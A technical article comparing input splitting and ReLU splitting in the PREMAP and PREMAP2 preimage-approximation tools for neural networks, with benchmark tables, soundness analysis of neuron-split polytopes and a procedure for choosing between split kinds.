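
PREMAP2 therefore skips the bounding computation for the side that the sample missed. This is always sound for an under-approximation, because leaving out inputs can only reduce coverage, and here the loss is small. An over-approximation must contain every input in the preimage, so a solver cannot discard a side just because the sample missed it. The solver must either prove that the side is empty or keep a set that covers it, such as the part of the previous polytope on that side.

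These one-sided splits are efficient because they make a neuron exact and leave one region to bound instead of two. PREMAP's balance rule scores them zero, so it avoids them whenever another neuron divides the points. PREMAP2's scores can select them when the neuron's relaxation is loose.

### Results on digit images

Zhang and colleagues tested ReLU splitting on a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. In the first test, every pixel could vary by a given amount, and PREMAP had to cover 75 percent of the inputs that the network still classified correctly.

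| Allowed change per pixel | Without multipliers: coverage, polytopes, time | With multipliers: coverage, polytopes, time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.000, 2, 3.2 s | 1.000, 2, 3.2 s |
| 0.07 | 0.752, 247, 130.7 s | 0.756, 40, 29.0 s |
| 0.08 | 0.751, 522, 305.9 s | 0.751, 290, 218.5 s |
| 0.09 | 0.165, 733, 507.1 s | 0.751, 563, 365.6 s |

At 0.07 and 0.08, the multipliers increased the time per polytope by about 30 to 40 percent, but PREMAP needed so many fewer polytopes that it finished sooner. At 0.09, PREMAP reached the target only with the multipliers.

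A small increase in the allowed change can turn a nearly trivial task into one that takes minutes. Going from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of a box with 784 inputs by about 10⁵². The number of polytopes grew far less, from 2 to 247 without multipliers, because the solver divides the box by neuron signs and does not have to cut each pixel's range.

In the second test, a small patch of pixels could take any values at all, while the rest of the image stayed the same.

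| Patch | Without multipliers: coverage, polytopes, time | With multipliers: coverage, polytopes, time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, centre | 1.000, 1, 2.6 s | 1.000, 1, 2.6 s |
| 4 × 4, centre | 0.382, 678, 456.0 s | 0.427, 678, 514.3 s |
| 7 × 7, corner | 0.842, 7, 6.1 s | 0.861, 7, 6.2 s |
| 8 × 7, corner | 0.033, 956, 488.8 s | 0.214, 954, 676.7 s |

The multipliers increased coverage here too, but the two hardest runs still fell far short of 75 percent. PREMAP handled a 49-pixel patch in the corner more easily than a 16-pixel patch in the centre, so the number of pixels alone is a poor guide to a patch's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect the output more and make more neurons unstable.

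When computing over-approximations in four patch tests, PREMAP produced the same number of polytopes and the same coverage with and without the multipliers, but took 6 to 10 percent longer with them. The tuning left nearly all the multipliers close to zero. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the objective is almost flat there, which would make gradient descent change the multipliers very little, but they did not test this.

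### Results on traffic signs

Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP2 with PREMAP on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. They placed patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels at random positions and let each pixel in a patch take any colour. Each run had ten minutes to reach a coverage of 0.9 for an under-approximation or 1.1 for an over-approximation. They tested a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

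The table gives the share of runs that reached the target. "Hard" excludes the tasks that needed no splitting.

| Network and approximation | PREMAP: all, hard | PREMAP2: all, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, under | 50%, 32% | 85%, 79% |
| Convolutional, under | 36%, 30% | 70%, 68% |
| Fully connected, over | 86%, 4% | 94%, 61% |
| Convolutional, over | 89%, 0% | 94%, 50% |

For over-approximations, the results across all tasks show little of the difference between PREMAP and PREMAP2, because the input box was often already tight enough. On the hard tasks, PREMAP almost never reached the target, while PREMAP2 reached it at least half the time. Hard under-approximations took PREMAP2 an average of 146 seconds on the fully connected network and 221 seconds on the convolutional one, compared with 420 and 425 seconds for PREMAP. These averages include runs that hit the time limit, so they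 understate how long PREMAP would have needed.

Average coverage is a less useful measure here because most runs covered either nearly all of the preimage or almost none of it. On the fully connected network, PREMAP's under-approximations had an average coverage of 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.48. Coverage lies between 0 and 1, so a standard deviation this large is possible only if most values are near 0 or 1.

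The convolutional network was harder even though it has fewer parameters. Its first layer alone has 28,800 ReLU neurons, so the solver has many more candidates to split and more neurons to bound each time. As with the digits, patches near the centre of the image took longer than patches near the edge.

Because Björklund and colleagues chose the weights on random patch tasks like these, the comparison may favour PREMAP2 slightly. But the improvement also appeared on the controllers. With ReLU splitting on Cartpole, PREMAP covered 26.6 percent of the preimage after ten minutes and about 4,660 iterations, while PREMAP2 reached 77.6 percent in 20.6 seconds and about 16 iterations. Each PREMAP2 iteration took roughly ten times as long but added far more coverage.

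### Which changes made the difference

Björklund and colleagues separated the effects of three of PREMAP2's changes by turning them on and off and tracking average coverage over time. They used traffic signs, house numbers and general photographs, with both types of network, and left out the tasks that needed no splitting. For under-approximations, the new rule for choosing neurons helped most, skipping empty sides also helped a lot, and updating the limits of other neurons had only a minor effect. Over-approximations showed a similar pattern.

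The tighter limits have a small effect partly because recomputing them after every split takes time, especially on convolutional networks, which offsets some of their benefit. Björklund and colleagues suggest turning this step off for larger networks. Another likely reason is that a patch has dozens of inputs, so many splits remove volume without shrinking the box.

Results from verification suggest that a faster and more direct update could still be worthwhile. *Clip-and-Verify* stores the linear bounds from the first pass and re-evaluates them after a split instead of recomputing them. In one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per region, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. It also tightens the limits of selected neurons directly, even when the box stays the same.

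Adding these updates to β-CROWN with ReLU splitting raised the number of verified problems from 60 to 63 on one set of image tasks, from 119 to 126 on a second and from 135 to 140 on a third. The average time per verified problem fell by a third on the first set and a fifth on the second, but rose by a tenth on the third. These figures do not carry over directly to coverage, because a tighter limit helps a verifier as soon as it settles a region but helps a preimage solver only if the polytope grows. The ablation of PREMAP2 tested only full recomputation and the updates that work through the box, so it does not show whether the direct method would add coverage faster.

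## Turning neuron splits into sound polytopes

A ReLU split divides a region by the sign of a pre-activation, with z(x) ≥ 0 in one part and z(x) < 0 in the other. Unlike the bounds from an input split, these conditions are often nonlinear in the inputs, so the solver has to replace them with linear inequalities. A careless replacement can make a supposed under-approximation include inputs that violate the output condition.

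### When the boundary is a hyperplane

For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the pre-activation z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs where z = 0 form a hyperplane (a straight line in two dimensions), so the split cuts a polytope into two polytopes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this on the parking task, where a ReLU split adds −0.99x₁ − x₂ + 0.97 ≥ 0 to one polytope and the reverse inequality to the other. The linear function in these inequalities is exactly z.

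A second-layer neuron receives the outputs of other ReLUs, so its boundary can bend wherever one of them switches. For z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1/2, with x and y between −1 and 1, the boundary is y = 1/2 where x is negative, x + y = 1/2 where both are positive, and x = 1/2 where y is negative. The inactive side is a pentagon. The active side is L-shaped and is not a polytope, because it contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 0).

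The bends disappear once the solver has fixed all the unstable neurons that feed z, directly or through other layers. In this example, splitting on the signs of x and y gives four quadrants. In one of them z is always −1/2, so that quadrant needs no further split. In the other three z equals x − 1/2, y − 1/2 or x + y − 1/2, so the boundary z = 0 is straight in each. The solver ends up with seven regions instead of two. If k unstable neurons feed z, it may need up to 2ᵏ regions before it splits on z.

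*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* describes an exact method that passes a set of inputs through the network and splits the set, where necessary, after each neuron. The earlier neurons are already fixed when it reaches the next one, so every cut is a hyperplane. PREMAP and PREMAP2 instead choose neurons from any layer, by balance or estimated error, so they may split on a deep neuron while the neurons feeding it are still unstable.

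### What a separating plane guarantees

For a bent boundary, Zhang and colleagues compute two linear functions of the inputs with

lo(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ up(x)

and build the separating inequalities from them. They add that any linear function between lo and up is a valid hyperplane for forming disjoint polytopes. If s is such a function, one polytope gets the constraint s(x) ≤ 0 and the other gets s(x) ≥ 0.

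The two polytopes are disjoint apart from their shared border, as they would be for any linear function s, but this is not enough for soundness. The output bounds for the inactive part assume that ReLU(z) = 0, so they are guaranteed only where z ≤ 0. The constraint s(x) ≤ 0 does not ensure that z ≤ 0.

A network with one input shows how this can fail. Let x lie between −1 and 1, with

z = ReLU(x) − 0.25 and f = 0.1 − ReLU(z),

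and let the output region be f ≥ 0. The condition holds as long as z ≤ 0.1, so the preimage is the interval from −1 to 0.35, with length 1.35.

Relaxing the first neuron gives αx − 0.25 ≤ z ≤ x/2 + 0.25. With α = 0, the lower bound is the constant −0.25, which the rule allows as a separator. It is negative everywhere, so the inactive polytope is the whole interval from −1 to 1 and the active one is empty. With the neuron inactive, f = 0.1, which satisfies the output condition, so the resulting under-approximation is the whole interval. But at x = 1, z is 0.75 and f is −0.65, which violates the condition. The coverage is 2/1.35 = 1.48, whereas a sound under-approximation has a coverage of at most 1.

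With this lower bound, the allowed separators are −0.25 + k(x + 1) for k between 0 and 0.5. They cross zero at x = 0.25/k − 1, so the result is sound if and only if k is at least about 0.185. If the solver uses α = 1 instead, the lower bound x − 0.25 crosses zero exactly where the neuron switches, and every allowed separator gives a sound result in this example, but the rule doesn't require that slope.

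In a footnote to the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues claim only that linear bounds on the neuron can approximate the region's boundary. An approximate boundary is fine for both kinds of output, as long as the solver accounts for which side the approximation errs on.

### Three pieces instead of two

The bounds on z do establish its sign in part of the region. Where lo(x) ≥ 0, the neuron is surely active, and where up(x) ≤ 0, it is surely inactive. Between these pieces lies a strip where lo(x) < 0 < up(x) and the bounds leave the sign open. All three pieces are polytopes if the original region is one, and they overlap at most along their borders. (Hjort and Rezine's verifier makes the same three-way cut.)

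In the one-input example, the upper bound x/2 + 0.25 shows that the neuron is inactive for x ≤ −0.5, and the lower bound with α = 1 shows that it is active for x ≥ 0.25. The strip runs from −0.5 to 0.25. The solver now recomputes the bounds on each piece:

- On the surely inactive piece, f = 0.1, so the polytope covers all of it.
- On the surely active piece, x is positive, so the first neuron is stable too and f = 0.35 − x. The polytope covers the inputs from 0.25 to 0.35.
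- On the strip, ReLU(x) is at most 0.25, so z is at most 0. The new limits show that the neuron is inactive here as well, and the polytope covers the whole strip.

Together the three polytopes cover the interval from −1 to 0.35, which is the exact preimage.

Much of the improvement comes from recomputing the bounds after the split. If the solver doesn't recompute them, it still relaxes the first neuron over the whole interval, and its output bound certifies nothing on the surely active piece. The original bound, computed before the split, certifies nothing on the strip.

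A solver can recover part of the strip by reusing the bounds it already has for the two signs of z. An input that satisfies the lower bounds for both the active and inactive cases belongs to the preimage whichever sign z has. In the example, the inactive bound is 0.1 and the active bound is −0.15 − x/2, so both are nonnegative up to x = −0.3.

| Construction | Inputs covered | Coverage | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
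| No split | −1 to −0.73 | 0.20 | yes |
| Separator −0.25 | −1 to 1 | 1.48 | no |
| Surely active and surely inactive pieces, old limits | −1 to −0.5 | 0.37 | yes |
| The same, plus strip inputs that satisfy both bounds | −1 to −0.3 | 0.52 | yes |
| Three pieces, new limits | −1 to 0.35 | 1.00 | yes |

The third piece increases the number of regions to bound after a split from two to three. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the region the strip fills, which can be most of it. For example, for z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1/2 with x and y between −1 and 1, the upper bound is (x + y + 1)/2, and the lower bound with both slopes at 1 is x + y − 1/2. The triangle where the neuron is surely inactive has area 0.5, and the triangle where it is surely active has area 1.125, so the strip covers 2.375 of the square's area of 4.

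In the worst case, the strip covers the whole region. For example, let z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.25, which equals |x| − 0.25, with x between −1 and 1. The upper bound is the constant 0.75, and if the solver gives both ReLUs the same slope, the lower bound is the constant −0.25. Neither bound reaches zero, so splitting on the sign of z achieves nothing. Splitting on the sign of x first makes z linear on both sides, which removes the strip. This suggests checking the strip's width before splitting a deep neuron. If the strip is wide, it is probably better to split one of the unstable neurons that feed into that neuron.

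### The rule for each kind of approximation

For an under-approximation, the polytope for the active part needs the inequality lo(x) ≥ 0, and the polytope for the inactive part needs up(x) ≤ 0. The neuron then has the assumed sign throughout each polytope, so the polytope's output bounds hold. Covering the strip between them requires separate bounds that assume neither sign. Leaving the strip out is also sound but loses coverage.

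An over-approximation needs looser inequalities, because every input in the preimage must lie in some polytope. The active part uses up(x) ≥ 0, which every input with z ≥ 0 satisfies, and the inactive part uses lo(x) < 0, which every input with z < 0 satisfies. Both polytopes extend across the strip, so they may overlap there.

If the output region of the one-input example is reversed to f ≤ 0, the preimage is the interval from 0.35 to 1. The separator −0.25 again gives the whole input range to the inactive part, where f = 0.1. This violates the new condition, so the solver returns an empty "over-approximation", even though the preimage fills almost a third of the input range. With the looser inequalities, the active polytope starts from x ≥ −0.5, and its output bound reduces this to x ≥ −0.3. The result contains the preimage and has a coverage of 2.

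Adding up the volumes of overlapping polytopes overstates the volume of their union. Counting each sampled point once avoids this. Alternatively, we can use the same three pieces as for an under-approximation, with upper bounds on the output instead of lower bounds. The pieces are disjoint and, with new limits on each, give the exact preimage in the reversed example.

The same rules apply to a region with several fixed neurons. An under-approximation needs the cautious inequality for every fixed neuron, and an over-approximation uses the looser one. The bounds on a later neuron may rely on the signs of earlier ones, because the polytope also includes the inequalities for those signs. Treating every strip as a separate region can produce up to 3ᵐ regions after m successive splits, instead of 2ᵐ.

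The order of the splits doesn't matter once every neuron is fixed, as long as the solver recomputes the separators. Suppose it splits on z first, when its bounds on z are loose, and on x later. After the second split, z is exactly x − 0.25 on one side of the x split and −0.25 on the other, so the strip is gone. A solver that still uses the old separator keeps the old error, even though no relaxation remains in the network.

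### When the wrong side does no harm

Some polytopes are sound wherever the separator lies, because ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z. Replacing ReLU(z) with either one therefore gives a valid lower bound on the neuron's output over the whole region. Replacing it with 0 gives a valid upper bound only where z ≤ 0, and replacing it with z does so only where z ≥ 0.

The sign of A, the neuron's coefficient in the bound on an output constraint, determines whether the solver needs a lower or an upper bound on the neuron's output.

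| Approximation | A positive | A negative |
|---|---|---|
| Under | sound with any separator | needs the cautious side |
| Over | needs the looser side | sound with any separator |

In the one-input example with f ≥ 0, A is −1, and the under-approximation fails. The over-approximation of the same region would be sound even with the separator −0.25. Reversing the output region changes A to 1, so the under-approximation would be sound and the over-approximation would fail.

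A solver could use this to skip the strip for some splits, but only if A has the right sign in the bounds for every output constraint, which is unlikely when a classifier compares one score with many others. The shortcut also fails if the solver has used the neuron's sign elsewhere, such as in a β multiplier or tighter limits on other neurons, because the resulting bounds also depend on that sign.

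### What the published algorithms specify

In the pseudocode for PREMAP2, Björklund and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the two parts of a split directly from the neuron, as the inputs with z < 0 and those with z ≥ 0. Each piece of the approximation contains the inputs in one part that also satisfy the output bounds. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of regions in their proof that a split never loses volume. These regions are sound, but they may have bent boundaries, so they are not always polytopes. A user who only needs to test whether an input belongs to the approximation can keep them in this form, checking the linear inequalities and running the network to get the sign of each split neuron.

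When PREMAP2 draws new samples from a polytope, it uses lo(x) < 0 for the inactive part and up(x) ≥ 0 for the active part. These looser inequalities suit over-approximation, and they also suit sampling because PREMAP2 checks the true signs afterwards. Using them in an under-approximation without that check would be a mistake.

PREMAP2's coverage estimate can also differ from the volume of the polytope it exports. PREMAP2 assigns each sampled point to a part by the split neuron's true sign at that point, then counts the points that satisfy the output bounds. In the one-input example, it would never test the inactive bounds on an input above 0.25, so the estimated coverage would stay below 100 percent even if the exported polytope were the whole interval. An exact volume calculation on that polytope would give 100 percent of the input range, although only 67.5 percent satisfies the condition.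 The problem cannot arise for the VCAS networks because they have a single hidden layer, so the proof that "clear of conflict" holds for 90 percent of its box is unaffected.

This argument concerns one sentence about separators. It doesn't show a fault in the released programs, which may well export polytopes more carefully than that sentence describes. The README on Ecosyste.ms' *Premap2* page says that the main function returns the path to its stored results, but doesn't specify which inequalities those results contain after a neuron split. Users who need the polytopes themselves should therefore test them.

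### Checks on the output

The simplest way to test an under-approximation is to draw points from each exported polytope, using only its inequalities, and run the network on them. One point that violates the output condition proves that the polytope is unsound. The solver's own samples are not enough, because the solver may have sorted them by neuron sign. In the one-input example, 32.5 percent of the faulty polytope violates the condition, so a test with ten random points would miss the error only 2 percent of the time.

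Finding smaller errors takes a more targeted search. A linear program can find the point of the polytope where up(x) is largest for each neuron treated as inactive, and where lo(x) is smallest for each neuron treated as active. The assumed sign is most doubtful at these points, so they are good inputs to run through the network. In the example, x/2 + 0.25 is largest at x = 1, and a single run of the network there exposes the error. A wrong sign shows that the polytope extends beyond the inputs for which its bounds were derived, but does not by itself prove that the polytope is unsound.

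An over-approximation needs the reverse test. The user draws points from the original input box, keeps those whose outputs satisfy the condition, and checks that each lies in at least one polytope. A single point outside all of them proves the over-approximation unsound. Counting how many polytopes contain each point also reveals overlaps, which matter if the user adds up the polytopes' volumes.

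Sampling can find errors but can't rule them out. To prove that an under-approximation is sound, a user can compute new lower bounds on the output constraints over a box around each polytope, without assuming any neuron's sign. The user then minimises these bounds over the polytope with linear programs. If every minimum is at least zero, the polytope is sound. These bounds will often be too loose because they don't use the neuron splits. In that case, the user can run a complete verifier that accepts linear input constraints to search each polytope for a violation of each output constraint. For the digit classifier with pixels varying by 0.09, PREMAP returned 563 polytopes, so comparing the correct digit with the nine others would take 5,067 such queries.

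## Deciding which kind of split to use

ReLU splits need more care than input splits to produce sound polytopes, so they are worth using only when they reach the target coverage sooner or when input splits cannot reach it at all. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing mainly by the number of inputs, with input splitting for few and ReLU splitting for many. The published tests support this advice for images. For problems with few inputs, the better choice also depends on the number of neurons, the size of the input box, and whether the user wants an under-approximation or an over-approximation.

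### The same program with each kind of split

Zhang and colleagues used PREMAP to compute under-approximations for the three controllers, once with input splitting and once with ReLU splitting. In each test, they let one input vary over a narrow range of width 0.1.

| Controller | Input splitting: coverage, polytopes, time | ReLU splitting: coverage, polytopes, time |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 78.0%, 3, 4.2 s | 75.3%, 106, 12.6 s |
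| Lunarlander | 75.1%, 36, 35.1 s | 75.1%, 134, 14.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 94.5%, 2, 3.6 s | 75.0%, 226, 34.9 s |

Input splitting needed fewer polytopes than ReLU splitting every time. Zhang and colleagues explain that one input cut can stabilise several neurons at once, while a ReLU split deals with one neuron per iteration. On Dubinsrejoin, a single cut raised coverage to 94.5 percent, so the times there understate the advantage of input splitting.

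On Lunarlander, however, ReLU splitting took 40 percent as long as input splitting. It needed 3.7 times as many polytopes, but each took 0.11 seconds instead of 0.97. Input cuts take longer because, with eight inputs, PREMAP's greedy rule bounds 16 candidate halves for every cut, while a ReLU split requires bounding only two parts.

Across the three controllers, input splitting took 9 to 12 times as long per polytope as ReLU splitting. But ReLU splitting needed 35 times as many polytopes on Cartpole and 113 times as many on Dubinsrejoin, so it was slower overall on both. Start-up time inflates the per-polytope ratio on these two controllers, where input splitting produced only two or three polytopes.

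### Wider boxes and a better choice of neurons

Björklund and colleagues ran PREMAP and PREMAP2 with ReLU splitting on the same controllers. They used wider input boxes that match boxes from PREMAP's input-splitting tests, so the results can be compared across the two papers. The targets were 0.75 for under-approximations and 1.25 for over-approximations. Each cell gives the coverage, the number of regions and the time.

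| Task | PREMAP, input splits | PREMAP, ReLU splits | PREMAP2, ReLU splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, under | 0.755, 66, 30.6 s | 0.266, 4,662, 600 s | 0.776, 16, 20.6 s |
| Lunarlander, under | 0.751, 97, 76.2 s | 0.488, 4,930, 600 s | 0.750, 172, 30.0 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, under | 0.751, 211, 182.8 s | 0.000, 3,725, 600 s | 0.465, 1,421, 596 s |
| Cartpole, over | 1.246, 22, 11.5 s | 1.237, 98, 11.5 s | 1.235, 10, 3.1 s |
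| Lunarlander, over | 1.249, 90, 72.3 s | 1.232, 53, 8.4 s | 1.195, 11, 1.6 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, over | 1.242, 20, 18.7 s | 1.250, 1,866, 221.1 s | 1.238, 10, 2.1 s |

The two groups used different set-ups. Björklund and colleagues ran these tests on four CPU cores, because a GPU adds overhead for such small networks. They averaged ten runs, each limited to ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues designed PREMAP to use a GPU and limited each run to 1,000 iterations.

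Even so, PREMAP ran at a similar speed in both papers. With ReLU splitting, it took 0.11 to 0.15 seconds per polytope in Zhang and colleagues' narrow-box tests and 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per region in the under-approximation runs above. Hardware therefore probably explains little of the difference between long runs, but it matters more for runs of a second or two. For example, PREMAP needed no splits to over-approximate the VCAS preimage in either paper, but took 1.05 seconds in one and 0.08 seconds in the other.

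Widening the box reversed the result on Lunarlander. PREMAP's ReLU splitting was faster than its input splitting on the narrow box, but on the wide box it covered less than half of the preimage in ten minutes. Having too few samples may have contributed. If the program started with 10,000 points, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the 4,930 regions from ReLU splitting would have had about two points each on average, compared with about 100 for each of the 97 regions from input splitting.

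PREMAP2, which chooses which neurons to split by how much relaxation error they cause, was faster than PREMAP's input splitting in five of the six cases. The exception was Dubinsrejoin's under-approximation, where PREMAP2 was still at 46.5 percent after ten minutes, while input splitting reached the target in about three. Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin both have eight inputs, so the number of inputs cannot explain why ReLU splitting succeeded on Lunarlander but stalled on Dubinsrejoin. The cause could be Dubinsrejoin's larger number of hidden neurons (512 versus 128) or of output constraints (six versus three).

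This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of split, because PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a region has too few and skips sides that appear empty. Extra samples could help input splitting too, but neither paper tests input splitting with PREMAP2's improvements.

ReLU splitting also did well on the two smallest networks. On the parking task, which has two inputs and 20 neurons, PREMAP2 covered the entire preimage, to within sampling error, with about four regions, while PREMAP's input splitting covered 94.5 percent with the same number. On VCAS, which has three inputs that vary and 21 neurons, PREMAP2 covered 96.4 percent with seven regions, while input splitting covered 90.8 percent with 15. Both programs stopped once they passed 90 percent, so these figures are not the highest coverage that either could reach. Still, the results show that having few inputs is not enough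 reason to rule out ReLU splitting.

### Images and other problems with many inputs

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe a program that splits only on inputs. Björklund and colleagues call the program ProbSpec. Given a probability distribution over the inputs, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the output satisfies a condition:

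1. Take the boxes with the highest probability and bound the network's output on each.
2. If the bounds prove that the condition holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
3. If they prove that the condition fails throughout the box, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and put both halves back in the queue.

ProbSpec works well on problems with few inputs. Boetius and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. ProbSpec averaged 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier program that ran on faster hardware.

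Björklund and colleagues then ran ProbSpec on their traffic-sign patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so a 3 × 3 patch has 27 varying inputs and a 6 × 6 patch has 108. The table gives the mean coverage on the hard cases and the share of runs that reached the target of 0.9 or 1.1 within ten minutes.

| Network and approximation | ProbSpec, input splits | PREMAP, ReLU splits | PREMAP2, ReLU splits |
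|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, under | 0.05, 4% | 0.37, 32% | 0.84, 79% |
| Convolutional, under | 0.05, 5% | 0.31, 30% | 0.69, 68% |
| Fully connected, over | 8.18, 0% | 2.05, 4% | 1.30, 61% |
| Convolutional, over | 17.61, 0% | 8.65, 0% | 1.94, 50% |

Even the original PREMAP, with its weaker rule for choosing which neurons to split, did much better than ProbSpec on the under-approximations. But the methods differ in more than the kind of split, because ProbSpec counts a box only if its bounds are conclusive for the whole box, whereas PREMAP and PREMAP2 can keep a polytope that covers part of a region.

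The max(x, y) example shows how much this matters in two dimensions. After the square [0, 1/2] × [0, 1/2] is cut into quarters, PREMAP covers 87.5 percent of it, while ProbSpec would count only the three quarters that the polytopes fill completely, or 75 percent. After the next round of cuts, the figures are 96.9 and 93.8 percent. ProbSpec always misses twice as much of the square as PREMAP does. With dozens of inputs the loss could be much greater, because a box has to be very small before the bounds can classify all of it.

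More fundamentally, though, each input cut narrows the bounds less as the number of inputs grows. If d inputs contribute equally to the range of a first-layer pre-activation, halving one input's interval narrows that range by a fraction 1/(2d). That is 25 percent for two inputs, 6 percent for eight and less than 0.5 percent for 108. Cutting each of the 27 inputs of the smallest patch once would produce 2²⁷ boxes, or about 134 million. By contrast, splitting a neuron removes all of its relaxation error, however many inputs it has.

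Albool and Shoukry saw the effect on whole images, where every pixel could vary. They took an earlier method that splits the input box and adapted it to their networks, which have polynomial activations. Its under-approximation was empty in all 108 runs, and its over-approximation was the entire input box in 105 of them, although the true preimage filled about half of the box. The median run made 4,095 splits, producing 4,096 boxes. If the tree is balanced, each box results from 12 splits, so at least 772 of the 784 pixels in a digit image still have their full range.

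### A fairness test with two neurons

Björklund and colleagues also compared PREMAP2 with ProbSpec on a fairness problem with few inputs. A network predicts whether a person has a high income, and the test measures how often it predicts a high income for women and for men. The network does not receive a person's sex as an input, but other inputs may correlate with it. A probability distribution describes the inputs for each group.

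The first network has three inputs and two hidden neurons. The second has five inputs and hidden layers of ten and five neurons. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the share of each group that the network classifies as high-income.

| Network and group | PREMAP2, ReLU splits | ProbSpec, input splits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons, women | 0.584 (both bounds) | 0.564 to 0.574 |
| 2 neurons, men | 0.695 (both bounds) | 0.678 to 0.688 |
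| 15 neurons, women | 0.511 to 0.532 | 0.464 to 0.554 |
| 15 neurons, men | 0.669 to 0.685 | 0.633 to 0.708 |

On the first network, PREMAP2 split on both neurons. This left no relaxation error, so its under- and over-approximations were identical. ProbSpec left a gap of 0.01 for each group because boxes can follow a slanted border only in steps. PREMAP with input splitting would probably leave a smaller gap, since its polytopes can have slanted sides.

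But closing the gap did not make the probabilities more accurate. PREMAP2 estimates them from weighted samples, and its results varied between random seeds by about 0.015 for men and 0.026 for women, which is more than ProbSpec's gap. Its average for each group also lies above ProbSpec's upper bound. ProbSpec avoids sampling error because many distributions have an exact formula for the probability of a box. So input cuts may be better for users who need guaranteed probabilities, even if neuron splits describe the preimage exactly.

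On the second network, PREMAP2 took 33 to 36 seconds on average and produced narrower ranges than ProbSpec did in ten minutes. Björklund and colleagues conclude that this network violates the fairness threshold. For the first network, they give the threshold as a difference of 0.15 between the groups, but the average bounds for the second establish a difference of only 0.669 − 0.532 = 0.137. Boetius and colleagues instead define the criterion as a ratio, with 0.8 as a common threshold. The ratio of women's share to men's is at most 0.532 / 0.669 = 0.795, which violates that threshold, but by less than the sampling error. In this test, neuron splits narrowed the bounds faster, but the results do not settle whether the network is fair.

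### Gaps in the evidence

Only one published test compares the two kinds of split within the same program. It covers only under-approximations, for three controllers with one narrow box each, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs. The results can also change sharply with the box. On Dubinsrejoin, input splitting needed two polytopes when one coordinate ranged from −0.1 to 0, but 211 when it ranged from −0.1 to 0.1.

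The controller tests varied at most eight inputs and the traffic-sign tests at least 27, so the range in between is also untested. The test within PREMAP used only its greedy rule for choosing input cuts. ProbSpec scores candidate cuts with interval arithmetic, which takes much less computation. A similarly fast rule might have let input splitting beat ReLU splitting on Lunarlander.

Nearly all the results come from people testing their own programs, and the papers on PREMAP and PREMAP2 share an author. Marzari and colleagues, a separate group, also tested PREMAP, but they were comparing it with their own method, RF-ProVe. On Dubinsrejoin, with a target of 90 percent, PREMAP reached 78.7 percent after more than 650 seconds and over 1,000 polytopes. RF-ProVe reached 90.1 percent in 66 seconds with 136 polytopes, but 0.3 percent of its result violated the output condition. This suggests that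 PREMAP can fall short of high targets even with only eight inputs, but it doesn't show which kind of split is better.

### A procedure for choosing

Given these gaps, a short trial on the actual problem is more reliable than a fixed rule. The following steps keep it short:

1. **Count the inputs that vary.** A 4 × 4 patch on a grey image has 16 varying inputs, even though the image has 784 pixels. With several dozen or more, go straight to ReLU splitting. With fewer, continue with the steps below.
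2. **Count the unstable neurons.** The first bounding step provides this number. If k neurons are unstable on the whole box, fixing all of them takes at most 2ᵏ regions and leaves no relaxation error. With ten unstable neurons, that is at most 1,024 regions, so ReLU splitting can realistically finish. With hundreds, it will probably fix only a few of them in each region.
3. **Try one cut along each input.** Count how many neurons become stable in each half. If a single cut stabilises many neurons, input splitting is promising.
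4. **Run both kinds of split for the same short time,** such as one minute. Use the same box, output region, sample size and hardware. In PREMAP, only the setting SplitOnInput has to change. Test under-approximations and over-approximations separately, because the faster kind may differ.
5. **Compare the coverage gained per second,** then check whether the number of polytopes is acceptable.

For the comparison in step 5, let c₀ be the coverage of the first polytope and c₁ the coverage after t seconds. The rate is

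|c₁ − c₀| / t.

Björklund and colleagues used this measure to compare rules for choosing neurons. Both trials start from the same unsplit box, so c₀ should be nearly the same. In the narrow-box Lunarlander test, both kinds of split reached 75.1 percent, so ReLU splitting gained coverage 35.1 / 14.2 = 2.5 times as fast, whatever the value of c₀.

An under-approximation may stay empty for many splits and then grow quickly, so it is better to extend a trial that is still at zero than to reject that kind of split. Progress also tends to slow near the target, so the rate in the second half of a trial is a better guide than the average. Small differences between trials may be noise, since two results near 50 percent can differ by 1.4 percentage points by chance if each trial estimates its coverage from 10,000 separate points in the preimage.

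If the target is close to 100 percent, the number of unstable neurons matters more than the early rate, because input splitting may never reach the exact preimage.

The user may also have more work to do after the faster run. On Lunarlander, ReLU splitting saved 20.8 seconds but produced 98 more polytopes. If the user spends more than about 0.2 seconds on each polytope afterwards, input splitting is faster overall. Computing exact volumes or running a verifier on each polytope could easily take that long. With three output constraints, a full check would take 108 verifier queries for the 36 polytopes from input splitting and 402 for the 134 from ReLU splitting. Someone who only wants to test whether a given input is in the approximation can use the larger set, since the test only involves checking a few thousand inequalities.

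## Using both kinds of split in one run

Input splits may work better in one part of the input box and neuron splits in another. PREMAP uses only one kind per run, so it can't take advantage of this. The geometry doesn't require this restriction, and a solver could choose the kind of split separately for each region.

### Why a mixed tree is sound

An input split divides a region at a value of one input coordinate, and a ReLU split divides it where a neuron's pre-activation is zero. In both cases, the two parts together contain every input in the region and overlap at most along their border. The leaves of a tree that uses both kinds of split therefore still cover the whole input box.

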